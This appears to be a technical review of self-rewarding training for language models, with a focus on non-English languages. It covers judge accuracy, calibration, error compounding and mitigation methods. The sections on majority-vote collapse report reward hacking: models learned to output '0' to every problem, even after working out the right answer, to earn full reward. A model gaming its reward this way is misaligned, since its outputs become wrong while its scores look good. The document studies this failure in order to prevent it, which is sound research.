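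A separate reward model avoids part of this problem, because it may not have the same gaps as the model that writes the answers. Hong and colleagues used their English-trained reward models to label answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained Qwen on the labelled answers with DPO. Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by 9.5 points on average. Labels from the reward models trained on translated pairs gave similar results, at most 1.5 points better.

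## Which tasks and conditions make self-judgement accurate

Self-reward can improve a model only if the model ranks its own answers better than chance, which accuracy on other models' answers doesn't guarantee.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a number. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of a policy's answers, for example the share that are correct. A judge $g$ gives each answer a score $s_g$, and a rule $w$ turns the score into a weight. The gap is the improvement from weighting the answers this way:

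$$\pi_g(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,w\big(s_g(x,y)\big),\qquad \mathrm{gap}(\pi,g)=J(\pi_g)-J(\pi)$$

In self-reward, the same model writes answers and judges them. The simplest way to use its judgements is to give answers that pass a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. If each answer is instead weighted by $w=e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is its score and $\beta$ is the penalty strength, the reweighted policy $\pi_g$ is the best policy for the penalised RLHF objective. Weighting leaves the average quality of answers unchanged if the scores are unrelated to quality, and lowers it if bad answers tend to score higher.

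Suppose a model is right on 40% of its samples and draws two answers to a question. Both are right 16% of the time and both are wrong 36% of the time. The judge's choice matters only in the other 48% of cases, when one answer is right and the other is wrong.

| Judge's accuracy on a right–wrong pair | Right answer chosen from such a pair | Right answer chosen from any two samples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
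| 50% | 50% | 40.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 44.8% | 4.8 points |
| 80% | 80% | 54.4% | 14.4 points |

If a model is right with probability $p$, using a judge with accuracy $a$ to choose between two of its samples raises accuracy by $2p(1-p)(a-\tfrac12)$. This gain is small when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. For example, the smallest Qwen model in the self-consistency experiments solved 2.8% of Swahili mathematics problems, so an 80% accurate judge would add 1.6 percentage points.

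Training can also raise a test score for reasons other than good judgement. In Song and colleagues' experiments, two Qwen-1.5 models gained more in the first round than the gap could explain. The team attributes the excess to the models learning the required answer format.

### Model size and type of task

Song and colleagues had pretrained Qwen, Llama and Yi models answer each question 128 times and judge every answer. They report that on school-level and competition mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly all judging methods. However, a later table shows a gain of 3.4 points for the smallest Qwen-2 model with one of these methods.

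Larger models did better relative to the errors they had left to fix. The team divided the gap by the distance to a perfect score, and this relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute when the judgements were written and scored. The absolute gap showed no such trend, because larger models make fewer mistakes. Their mistakes are also harder to catch, since the gap shrank as the model writing the answers grew and the judge stayed the same.

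Among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, benefited from judging its own answers to 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, even though these are hard to solve but easy to check and so should suit self-judgement. Filtering raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the gain for the three smaller models was close to zero. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models couldn't reason well enough to apply the rules, and that their pretraining data contained much less checking of sudoku than of mathematics.

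On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero for models of every size. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 41.5% of the questions in Natural Questions correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. The team attributes this to missing knowledge, since a model that lacks the relevant fact can't recover it by reasoning.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) had a more favourable result in *The Future of Facts*, where models could recognise a correct statement before they could produce it. They found this by training eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real facts. Models could neither state nor verify facts that had very little coverage in the training data. They could verify facts with more coverage, and could both state and verify facts with still more.

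The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the correct answer and a wrong alternative, whereas Song and colleagues used the model's own samples. Recognising a correct answer doesn't help if the model never samples it. Models can also still accept outdated answers. After Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, models gave the new answer but accepted both as true.

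### Confidence and correctness in English

A model's confidence in its own answer can also serve as a self-reward. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this confidence in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then read its answer and chose "True" or "False". The probability it assigned to "True" was its confidence.

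Researchers assess confidence in two ways. Calibration compares it with the actual rate of success, so 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_b$ by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{mean confidence in }B_b-\text{accuracy in }B_b\,\big|$$

The other measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

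Self-reward depends more on ranking than on calibration. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a constant, changes the confidence in "True" without changing the order of the answers. AUROC measures ranking, but it isn't quite the right measure because it usually compares answers to different questions. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to two right answers to an easy question and 20% to two wrong answers to a hard one. Its AUROC is perfect, but neither question yields a useful preference pair for DPO.

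In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, answers to which the model gave more than 50% confidence were much more likely to be right than its average answer, and the difference grew with model size. Calibration was good after the model had seen 20 examples of the task but poor without examples, when its confidence often stayed near 50%. Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them helped on short answers, but less on code and mathematics.

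The models' own samples were harder for them to judge than the human-written options in multiple-choice tests. Samples from smaller models were easier to judge for models of every size, which agrees with Song and colleagues' finding about larger models' errors. Preference training also worsened calibration, but a single temperature adjustment mostly corrected it on three tests.

### Finding errors without outside feedback

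Self-correction is a harder test, because the model has to find an error in its answer and then fix it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models reconsider their answers without outside feedback. One task was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Reconsidering removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Mistral Large improved from 34.6% to 65.0%.

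This could just come from having a second attempt, and the team didn't compare self-correction with drawing another sample. But Mistral replaced a correct solution with a wrong one in only 2.1% of all puzzles. A model that usually fails would have done so far more often if it had simply started again, so Mistral was probably checking its solutions.

On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Across the BBEH subtasks, gains were larger where answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). This correlation is only tentative evidence because two language models rated how verifiable the subtasks were.

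The main difficulty in self-correction seems to be locating the error. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could repair an error when told where it was but couldn't find it themselves. Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models fixed theirs at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) did report significant gains on complex tasks from correction without feedback, but it found that correction with outside sources was more stable.

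### Calibration in other languages

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in multiple-choice answers for eight model families. The table gives averages on MMMLU, a human translation of the MMLU knowledge test into 14 languages.

| Model family | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
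| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

AUROC was lower outside English for every model family, so rescaling the confidence scores would not fully fix the problem. A low calibration error can also hide poor judgement. Llama 3's calibration error was 8.2% in Yoruba, compared with 13.9% in French, but it answered only 27.4% of the four-option Yoruba questions correctly. A model that guesses on such questions and always reports confidence near 25% is well calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

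Some of the reported calibration errors may be wrong. For Llama 3 in Chinese, the paper reports 23.1% accuracy, an expected calibration error of 41.9% and an AUROC of 0.51. Together these imply an average squared error between confidence and correctness of at least about 0.35, but the paper reports 0.20.

More recent models have smaller losses outside English. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option. Across 13 languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Confidence thresholds set to give 95% accuracy on accepted answers in English gave 93.6% in German, 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil.

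The type of task also mattered. Accuracy barely fell when models identified a text's topic, but it fell by 9.8 points when they judged whether one sentence followed from another. It fell by 37 points in Swahili on human-translated toxicity judgements. Grading an open-ended answer is probably more like judging inference or toxicity than identifying a topic.

No single correction to a model's confidence works for every language and model. Du and colleagues found that most models became more overconfident outside English, but Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 3 was underconfident there. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction training can raise confidence in low-resource languages without raising accuracy. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), a Llama model was more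 accurate on French encyclopedia texts than on English ones but stated higher confidence on the English texts.

### Whether asking in English helps

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the language of the prompt asking the model to judge it. The study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi.

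On average, the language of the judging instruction changed AUROC by at most 0.02 and ECE by at most 0.04. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three tests. Confidence was poorly calibrated, with average calibration errors from 0.27 to 0.37, so English instructions don't generally fix this. Individual verdicts could still change completely, as when one correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 under English or French instructions and less than 0.001 under Chinese or Hindi ones. The words "True" and "False" stayed in English throughout, which may have influenced the results.

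The subject of the question may matter more than the language of the judging instructions. *MlingConf* (2024) compared five languages and found that English gave the best confidence estimates on general questions, while the local language did best on questions tied to a particular culture. The small advantage of English judging instructions in *mR3* may therefore not extend to local knowledge. None of these studies measured implicit rewards, which the English prompt did improve in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

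### Five conditions, from the best supported to the least

1. **A capable base model.** Accuracy rose with model size in the experiments of Song and of Kadavath. It also differs widely between two versions of one model in Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*: Llama 3.1 judged 65.7% of RewardBench pairs correctly with 8 billion parameters and 84.0% with 70 billion.
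2. **Checkable answers.** Logic puzzles and sudoku produced the largest gains, but the sudoku results show that a model must also be able to carry out the check. A fact has a definite answer and can still be impossible to check from memory.
3. **A language well covered in training.** For Llama 3, Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.66 between AUROC and a language's share of web pages, across more than 100 languages. This is only a correlation, and base models differ. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy on average in Du and colleagues' tests, compared with 4.0 for those built on Gemma 4.
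4. **Agreement among samples.** A right answer that appears in 40% of samples wins a vote if the wrong answers are scattered, but loses if 45% of samples share the same mistake. Elhady and colleagues report that training on agreement across languages raised Llama-3-8B from 31.6% to 59.2% on Swahili mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B had not improved. Open-ended answers rarely match exactly, so the evidence is mostly about short final answers.
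5. **Large score margins.** Judges do better when the difference in quality is obvious. The larger Llama model in Yu and colleagues' comparison was right on 97.2% of ordinary chat pairs and 70.2% of difficult ones. But a developer sees only the difference between scores, which can be large for the wrong reason, such as length. None of these studies tested whether the margin between two answers to the same prompt predicts accuracy outside English.

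### A test for a new language

A developer can test a scorer in a new language with about 200 pairs:

1. Native speakers write 200 prompts of the kind that users would send.
2. The model in training answers each prompt several times, and the developer forms one pair per prompt in the way that training will.
3. Two speakers independently mark the better answer without seeing the scores, and a third settles disagreements.
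4. The developer counts how often the scorer agrees with the speakers, counting each tie as half.

The prompts shouldn't be translations. Du and colleagues gave models the same test items translated by humans and by a language model, and accuracy was higher on the language model's translations in all 23 comparisons. Yeom and colleagues found major defects in as many as 10 of the 24 items they checked in Chinese and in Hindi, even though professionals had translated that test. Human labels matter too, because an automated judge marked 66% of the multiple-choice answers as correct, while human reviewers accepted only 38%.

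The number of pairs follows from the smallest accuracy worth detecting. To distinguish 0.60 from chance, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the developer needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.60-0.50}\right)^2\approx194$$

With 200 pairs, the scorer passes if it ranks at least 115 correctly. With 100 pairs, it needs at least 61, so a scorer whose true accuracy is 0.60 would fail more often than it passed. Labelling errors increase the number of pairs needed. If the speakers' final labels are wrong on a random 10% of pairs, a scorer with a true accuracy of 0.60 would have a measured accuracy of 0.58 on average, and the test would need about 300 pairs. Comparing two scorers takes many more pairs, about 1,500 for each to distinguish an accuracy of 0.65 from 0.60 if they judge separate sets.

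The developer should also compare the scorer with simple rules that only favour long answers or reject answers in the wrong language. Speakers can write 50 extra pairs in which one answer contains a single deliberate fault, such as the wrong level of formality. The scorer would have to judge at least 33 of these pairs correctly to show that it detects the fault.

A developer who uses a confidence threshold to decide which labels to keep needs separate labelled examples to set it. In Du and colleagues' experiments, accepted answers were 93.7% accurate with 50 examples per language and 94.7% accurate with 200, close to the 95% target.

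The speakers should also mark whether each answer is acceptable at all. If very few are, the developer would need to improve the answers, perhaps by training the model on more text in the language, before self-reward could help much.

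## What happens when scoring errors are fed back into training

A self-rewarding model trains on its own labels, and some of them are wrong. Random errors do less harm because they mostly cancel out over many pairs, while systematic errors push the policy in the same direction in every round.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose a scorer ranks each pair correctly with probability $p$, and its mistakes have nothing to do with what the answers contain. At the start of a DPO run, a wrong label pushes the policy as hard as a right one, but in the opposite direction. Compared with perfect labels, the average push towards the better answer shrinks by the factor

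$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

The factor is 0.30 at 65%, the cross-lingual reward's accuracy outside English, and 0.12 at 56%, the multilingual reward's accuracy. More data can make up for a weak signal, but the number of pairs needed grows roughly as $1/(2p-1)^2$. Compared with error-free labels, training needs about 11 times as many pairs at 65% accuracy and 69 times as many at 56%.

Random errors also limit how confident the policy becomes. If $z$ is the gap between the implicit rewards of the better and the worse answer, and $p$ is the fraction of labels that are correct, the average training update to $z$ is proportional to $p-\sigma(z)$, which reaches zero when $\sigma(z)=p$. With 65% accurate labels, the policy ends up with a 65% implicit preference for the better answer, so it ranks the two answers correctly but with too little confidence.

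A scorer can also reach 65% by being right on every pair for 65% of prompts and wrong on every pair for the rest, perhaps because those prompts call for a level of politeness that it misjudges. Training then improves the answers to most prompts but makes the others worse, and more data reinforces the mistake. Because reward accuracy is a single average, it can be the same for this scorer as for one that makes random errors.

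The one-round experiments of Yang and colleagues allow a rough check of whether gains are proportional to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the reward's accuracy. Length-controlled win rates outside English changed by +4.5 points with the cross-lingual reward, +1.5 with the multilingual reward and −3.7 with the translate-to-English reward. Scaling from the cross-lingual result gives +1.8 for the multilingual reward, close to the observed change, but only −0.9 for the translate-to-English reward. The larger observed loss may reflect systematic errors, which translation could have caused by hiding faults in the original wording. This evidence is weak because each accuracy comes from 400 pairs.

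### When the model's own probability is the reward

Feedback is easiest to follow when the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already gives it. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, each round squares every probability and rescales them so they add up to 1. If there are only two possible answers, this squares the odds between them. An answer with a probability of 60% starts at odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 2.25, 5.06 and 25.6 to 1 over three rounds.

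Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the model gives the right one 60% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Thai.

| | Right answer in English | Right answer in Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| Round 1 | 69% | 31% |
| Round 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Round 3 | 96% | 4% |

The same loop raises accuracy in English by 36 points, to nearly 100%, and lowers it in Thai by the same amount, to nearly zero. Average accuracy over the two languages stays at 50% throughout, so neither the average nor an English-only test would reveal the decline in Thai.

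If the right answer starts as the most likely one, its probability grows towards 100%, even if it starts without a majority. For example, if it starts at 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each, it rises to 57%, 84% and 99% over three rounds. In this idealised loop, accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer was right at the start. A smaller β speeds this up: with β = 0.1, a single round raises an answer's probability from 60% to 98.9%.

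Errors in an implicit reward can compound in a similar way. Suppose the reward is $\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training, and each round penalises movement from the current model with the same β. The best next policy is then proportional to $\pi_t^2/\pi_0$, so every difference between two implicit rewards doubles. If English preference training gave a good Thai answer an implicit reward 0.5 lower than a worse one, the gap would grow to 1, 2 and 4 over three rounds. DPO on pairs uses only the order of the scores, not their size, so real gaps won't double exactly, but training on these labels still reinforces the original mistake.

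### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* seems to give a more hopeful account of the log-probability loop. Its central quantity is the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the answer to which the model in round $t$ gives the highest probability. If that probability is always 0.6, κ is 1.67, and if it is always 1, κ takes its lowest possible value, 1.

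In the theory, a prompt counts as a failure if the model gives its top answer a probability of 1/2 or less, because picking the most likely token at each step may then miss that answer. Suppose a model starts an answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time, and "A" has two equally likely continuations while "B" has one. Picking the most likely token at each step produces an answer with probability 0.3, although the answer that starts with "B" has probability 0.4.

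For one round with $n$ samples, the paper proves that there are hard cases in which every self-rewarding algorithm fails at a rate of at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. Ignoring constants, if $\log|\Pi|$ is 10 and $n$ is 100,000, the rate is 10% for a starting κ of 100. At a starting κ of 10,000 it reaches 100%, so one round can't be relied on at all.

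Over $T$ rounds, the paper gives an upper bound on the share of prompts where the final model's top answer has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{nc}}+\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up, and $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. Only the second term depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n$ = 10,000 and $c$ = 0.1, each extra round divides it by about 5.7. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

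The bound supports this conclusion less well than it appears to. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. The fading term is therefore never larger than the permanent term, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Long answers also weaken the bound, because even the most likely 200-token answer can have a probability of around $4\times10^{-20}$. With $c$ that small, the second term barely fades with any realistic number of samples, and the bound is far above 100%.

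More importantly, both bounds concern the probability that the model gives to its own favourite answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that answers every question with "0" and complete certainty has a perfect condition number. The paper presents its result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the Thai column in the table shows such amplification under the same reward. The theorem also assumes a much smaller β than the example, at most about 0.01 for 10,000 samples, and with a β that small a 60–40 lead would become near-certain in one round. The theorem guarantees that the model will become consistent, but whether that helps depends on which answers it favoured at the start.

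### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from the principle that a model can't create information by training on its own output. They suggest that self-reward instead makes the model's existing knowledge easier to reach, a process they call sharpening.

Sharpening can be useful because finding a model's most likely complete answer may require an enormous search, whereas computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A developer can sample many answers, keep the one with the highest self-reward and train the model to produce it directly. The number of samples needed depends on the probability of the top answer, as does the condition number. If that probability is one in a thousand, the developer needs about a thousand samples to have a good chance of drawing the answer. Huang and colleagues also analyse a looser version that accepts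 answers nearly as likely as the top one and needs far fewer samples.

The researchers acknowledge a "tacit assumption" that the most likely answer is useful, and their experiments partly support it. Choosing the most likely of 50 sampled answers often beat ordinary token-by-token decoding across seven models and six tasks. On competition mathematics, correct answers from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini tended to be more probable than incorrect ones.

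The assumption may hold less well in other languages. In their calibration study, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well outside English for all eight model families. Sharpening could still help on average in those languages, but it would reinforce more mistakes than in English.

### Does a model prefer its own answers?

A model's written judgements don't use its probabilities directly but may partly reflect them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes self-preference, where a judge favours its own text over text by people or other models, from self-recognition, where it can tell which text is its own, and a model can do either without the other.

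Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trace the bias to familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token. LLM judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores than human evaluators did, whether or not the judge had written it.

A model may be right to prefer its own answer, since a strong model often writes the better one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with known answers to separate justified preferences from mistaken ones. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and code. The better a model did at the tasks, the more accurately it judged the answers, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

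Most self-preference in strong models was justified. When the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer to a competition mathematics problem and only one of the two answers was right, its own was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's answer was rarely the wrong one. If the model is right in 95 of 100 such pairs and prefers its own answer in all 95, it can also prefer its own in four of the five pairs where it is wrong, and about 96% of its preferences for itself will still be justified.

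The 86% could arise without the judge having any bias toward its own text, because a judge that solves the problem again and makes the same mistake would choose the wrong answer even if another model had written it. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem, which suggests that at least some of these errors come from checking too little.

These results don't transfer directly to self-reward, because both answers in a self-rewarding pair come from the same model. A general preference for its own work therefore can't favour one over the other, but a preference for familiar text can favour whichever answer is more typical of the model, much as the log-probability reward does. In Thai or Swahili, the typical answer might be stiff and sound translated, while the unusual one might be idiomatic. Wataoka and Takahashi's finding makes this plausible but doesn't establish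 it.

Self-preference also matters when developers evaluate the trained model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family. It also cites a warning that simple comparisons can fail to separate this bias from real differences in quality. The two are hardest to separate on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference on such tasks and tries to reduce it by changing the style of the answers and the data used in later training.

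### Collapse under majority vote

Majority voting scores answers by counting how often the model gives each one, instead of asking the model to judge them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model attempted each problem 32 times, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then updated the model, and the updated model generated the answers for the next vote.

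At first this worked about as well as training with the correct answers. With two of the three training sets, the model reached the same peak accuracy on new competition problems as a model trained on correct answers. On all three, peak accuracy was about double the starting level. With the third and hardest set, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. Training for more than two passes over an easier set caused a similar collapse.

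After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This was a shortcut, since all 32 attempts at a problem earn full reward if they all give that answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports another example, from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. Asked how much sugar a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Both attempts received full reward.

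The odds-squaring example doesn't predict this kind of failure because it treats each question separately, so a question whose most likely answer is right can only improve. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, that training on majority votes drives the probability of the most likely answer to each prompt towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right. But a real model uses the same parameters for every question. Learning to write "0" everywhere can be easier than becoming consistent on thousands of separate problems, and it replaces correct answers with wrong ones.

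Shafayat and colleagues saw the milder pattern when they trained a model on 30 competition problems and tested it on the same ones. The model came to give the same answer every time it tried a given problem, for nearly all of the problems, but accuracy stayed high. They suspect that with so few problems, the model becomes consistent before it finds the shortcut, and the reward then stops changing its behavior.

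Rewarding agreement across languages wouldn't by itself stop a model from learning to always write "0". That answer is the same in English, Thai and Swahili, so the model would also get full marks for cross-lingual self-consistency if the comparison answers came from the model being trained. Elhady and colleagues' gains show that training can stop well before a model reaches this point.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that rewards based on a majority vote among a model's own answers can track rewards from verified answers, but says researchers haven't settled when label-free training works. It also cites evidence that some reported gains come from test problems in the training data or from rewards unrelated to correctness. A rise in accuracy after self-rewarded training therefore doesn't prove that the labels were good.

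### Weighting labels by their consistency

One way to limit the damage is to trust the labels less when the scorer keeps changing its mind. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, have the current model and the previous round's model rank the same five answers by implicit reward. Five answers form ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on nine of them, the consistency $C$ is 0.9. The method averages $C$ over all prompts and trains on each best–worst pair in both directions:

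$$C\cdot L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{best},\text{worst})+(1-C)\cdot L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{worst},\text{best})$$

With $C$ = 0.9, the loss is lowest when the policy has a 90% implicit preference for the best answer, so training no longer pushes it towards certainty.

The table gives average accuracy on five English tests of science, common sense and mathematics. The outside reward also used the correct answers to the training questions.

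| Model and reward | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain self-reward | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama-2, outside reward | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3, plain self-reward | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3, outside reward | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

CREAM prevented a nine-point fall in the weaker Llama-2's accuracy but raised it only about one point above where it started. Much of this protection didn't depend on measuring consistency, since a simpler penalty on large differences between the two answers' probability ratios kept Llama-2 at 48.1%. The outside reward added ten points, so Llama-2 had plenty of room to improve but couldn't supply the labels itself. Llama-3 gained three points from CREAM and finished above the Llama-3 version trained with the outside reward, which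 lost a point in its second round.

CREAM made the rankings more stable. On Llama-3, successive models trained with it agreed on 73% of pairs after one round and 92% after two, compared with 39% and 46% under plain self-reward. But stable rankings can be wrong, and ranking accuracy was still no higher than 70%. In the odds-squaring example, the answers are ranked in the same order in every round, so $C$ would be 1 and CREAM would change nothing. The method can reduce the effect of random errors, but not of a consistent bias. Filtering for pairs on which the written judgement and the implicit reward agree, as Zhou and colleagues do, has the same weakness when both scorers share the bias.

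CREAM also uses one value of $C$ for all prompts. If a developer trained on English and Swahili together, stable English rankings would raise the trust placed in unstable Swahili ones. Calculating $C$ separately for each language would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues tested only in English.

### Fixed models, easier problems and early stopping

Another approach is to keep the reward fixed while the policy changes. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the original model once and used them as labels throughout training. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best results with constantly updated votes. The model can no longer get a high reward by always answering "0", because its new answers don't change the stored labels.

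In the two-answer example with β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% reaches 96% after three rounds if both the reward and the reference model in the penalty move with the policy. It reaches 84% if one of them stays fixed at the starting model, and stops at 69% if both do. The same happens when the answer is wrong, so anchoring to the starting model slows or limits an error without correcting it. In practice, the cross-lingual reward also had a higher win rate in its second round when the reference model used for scoring was fixed than when it moved.

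Shafayat and colleagues also trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. They measured ease either by how often the model solved a problem, which requires knowing the correct answer, or, without labels, by the share of the model's answers that matched its most common one. Either way, the model avoided collapse over three passes through the data and did about as well as a model trained on the whole set with real labels. Selecting by agreement is riskier in a language the model handles less well, because it also picks problems the model consistently gets wrong.

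Early stopping needs a few real labels. Holding out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak on all the other test sets. That is a realistic number to label in one more language. An English set may not be a substitute, because in the cross-lingual experiment with Thai, the English length-controlled win rate peaked after one round while the Thai rate was still rising after two.

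Some warning signs can be detected without labels. When accuracy collapsed on DAPO, the self-reward suddenly jumped, and so did the policy's distance from the original model. A developer could watch for both, and for identical answers to unrelated questions. These checks would reveal a sudden collapse, but probably not a gradual shift towards plausible wrong answers in Thai.

### Following accuracy from round to round

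Measuring the scorer after every round would show whether its errors grow, but most of the measurements come from English. The original self-rewarding model's scoring accuracy rose slightly over its two rounds. In other languages, Yang and colleagues found that language-imbalance rewarding became less accurate as the model improved, but that method uses a fixed rule that training doesn't change. For the cross-lingual reward, they report only one set of accuracies, not one for each round. Win rates by round are only indirect evidence, because a small gain may come from a lack of good answers rather than from wrong labels.

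The claim that errors in an English-trained scorer compound in languages where it starts out wrong is therefore inferred rather than measured. Reward accuracy alone can't test it. In the odds-squaring example, the model ranks the two Thai answers the same way in every round, so its accuracy never changes while the answers it writes get much worse. A developer would have to keep a fixed set of answer pairs labelled by native speakers and check whether the score gaps on the wrongly ranked pairs widen. Native speakers would also have to rate new answers from each round, since the fixed pairs don't include them.
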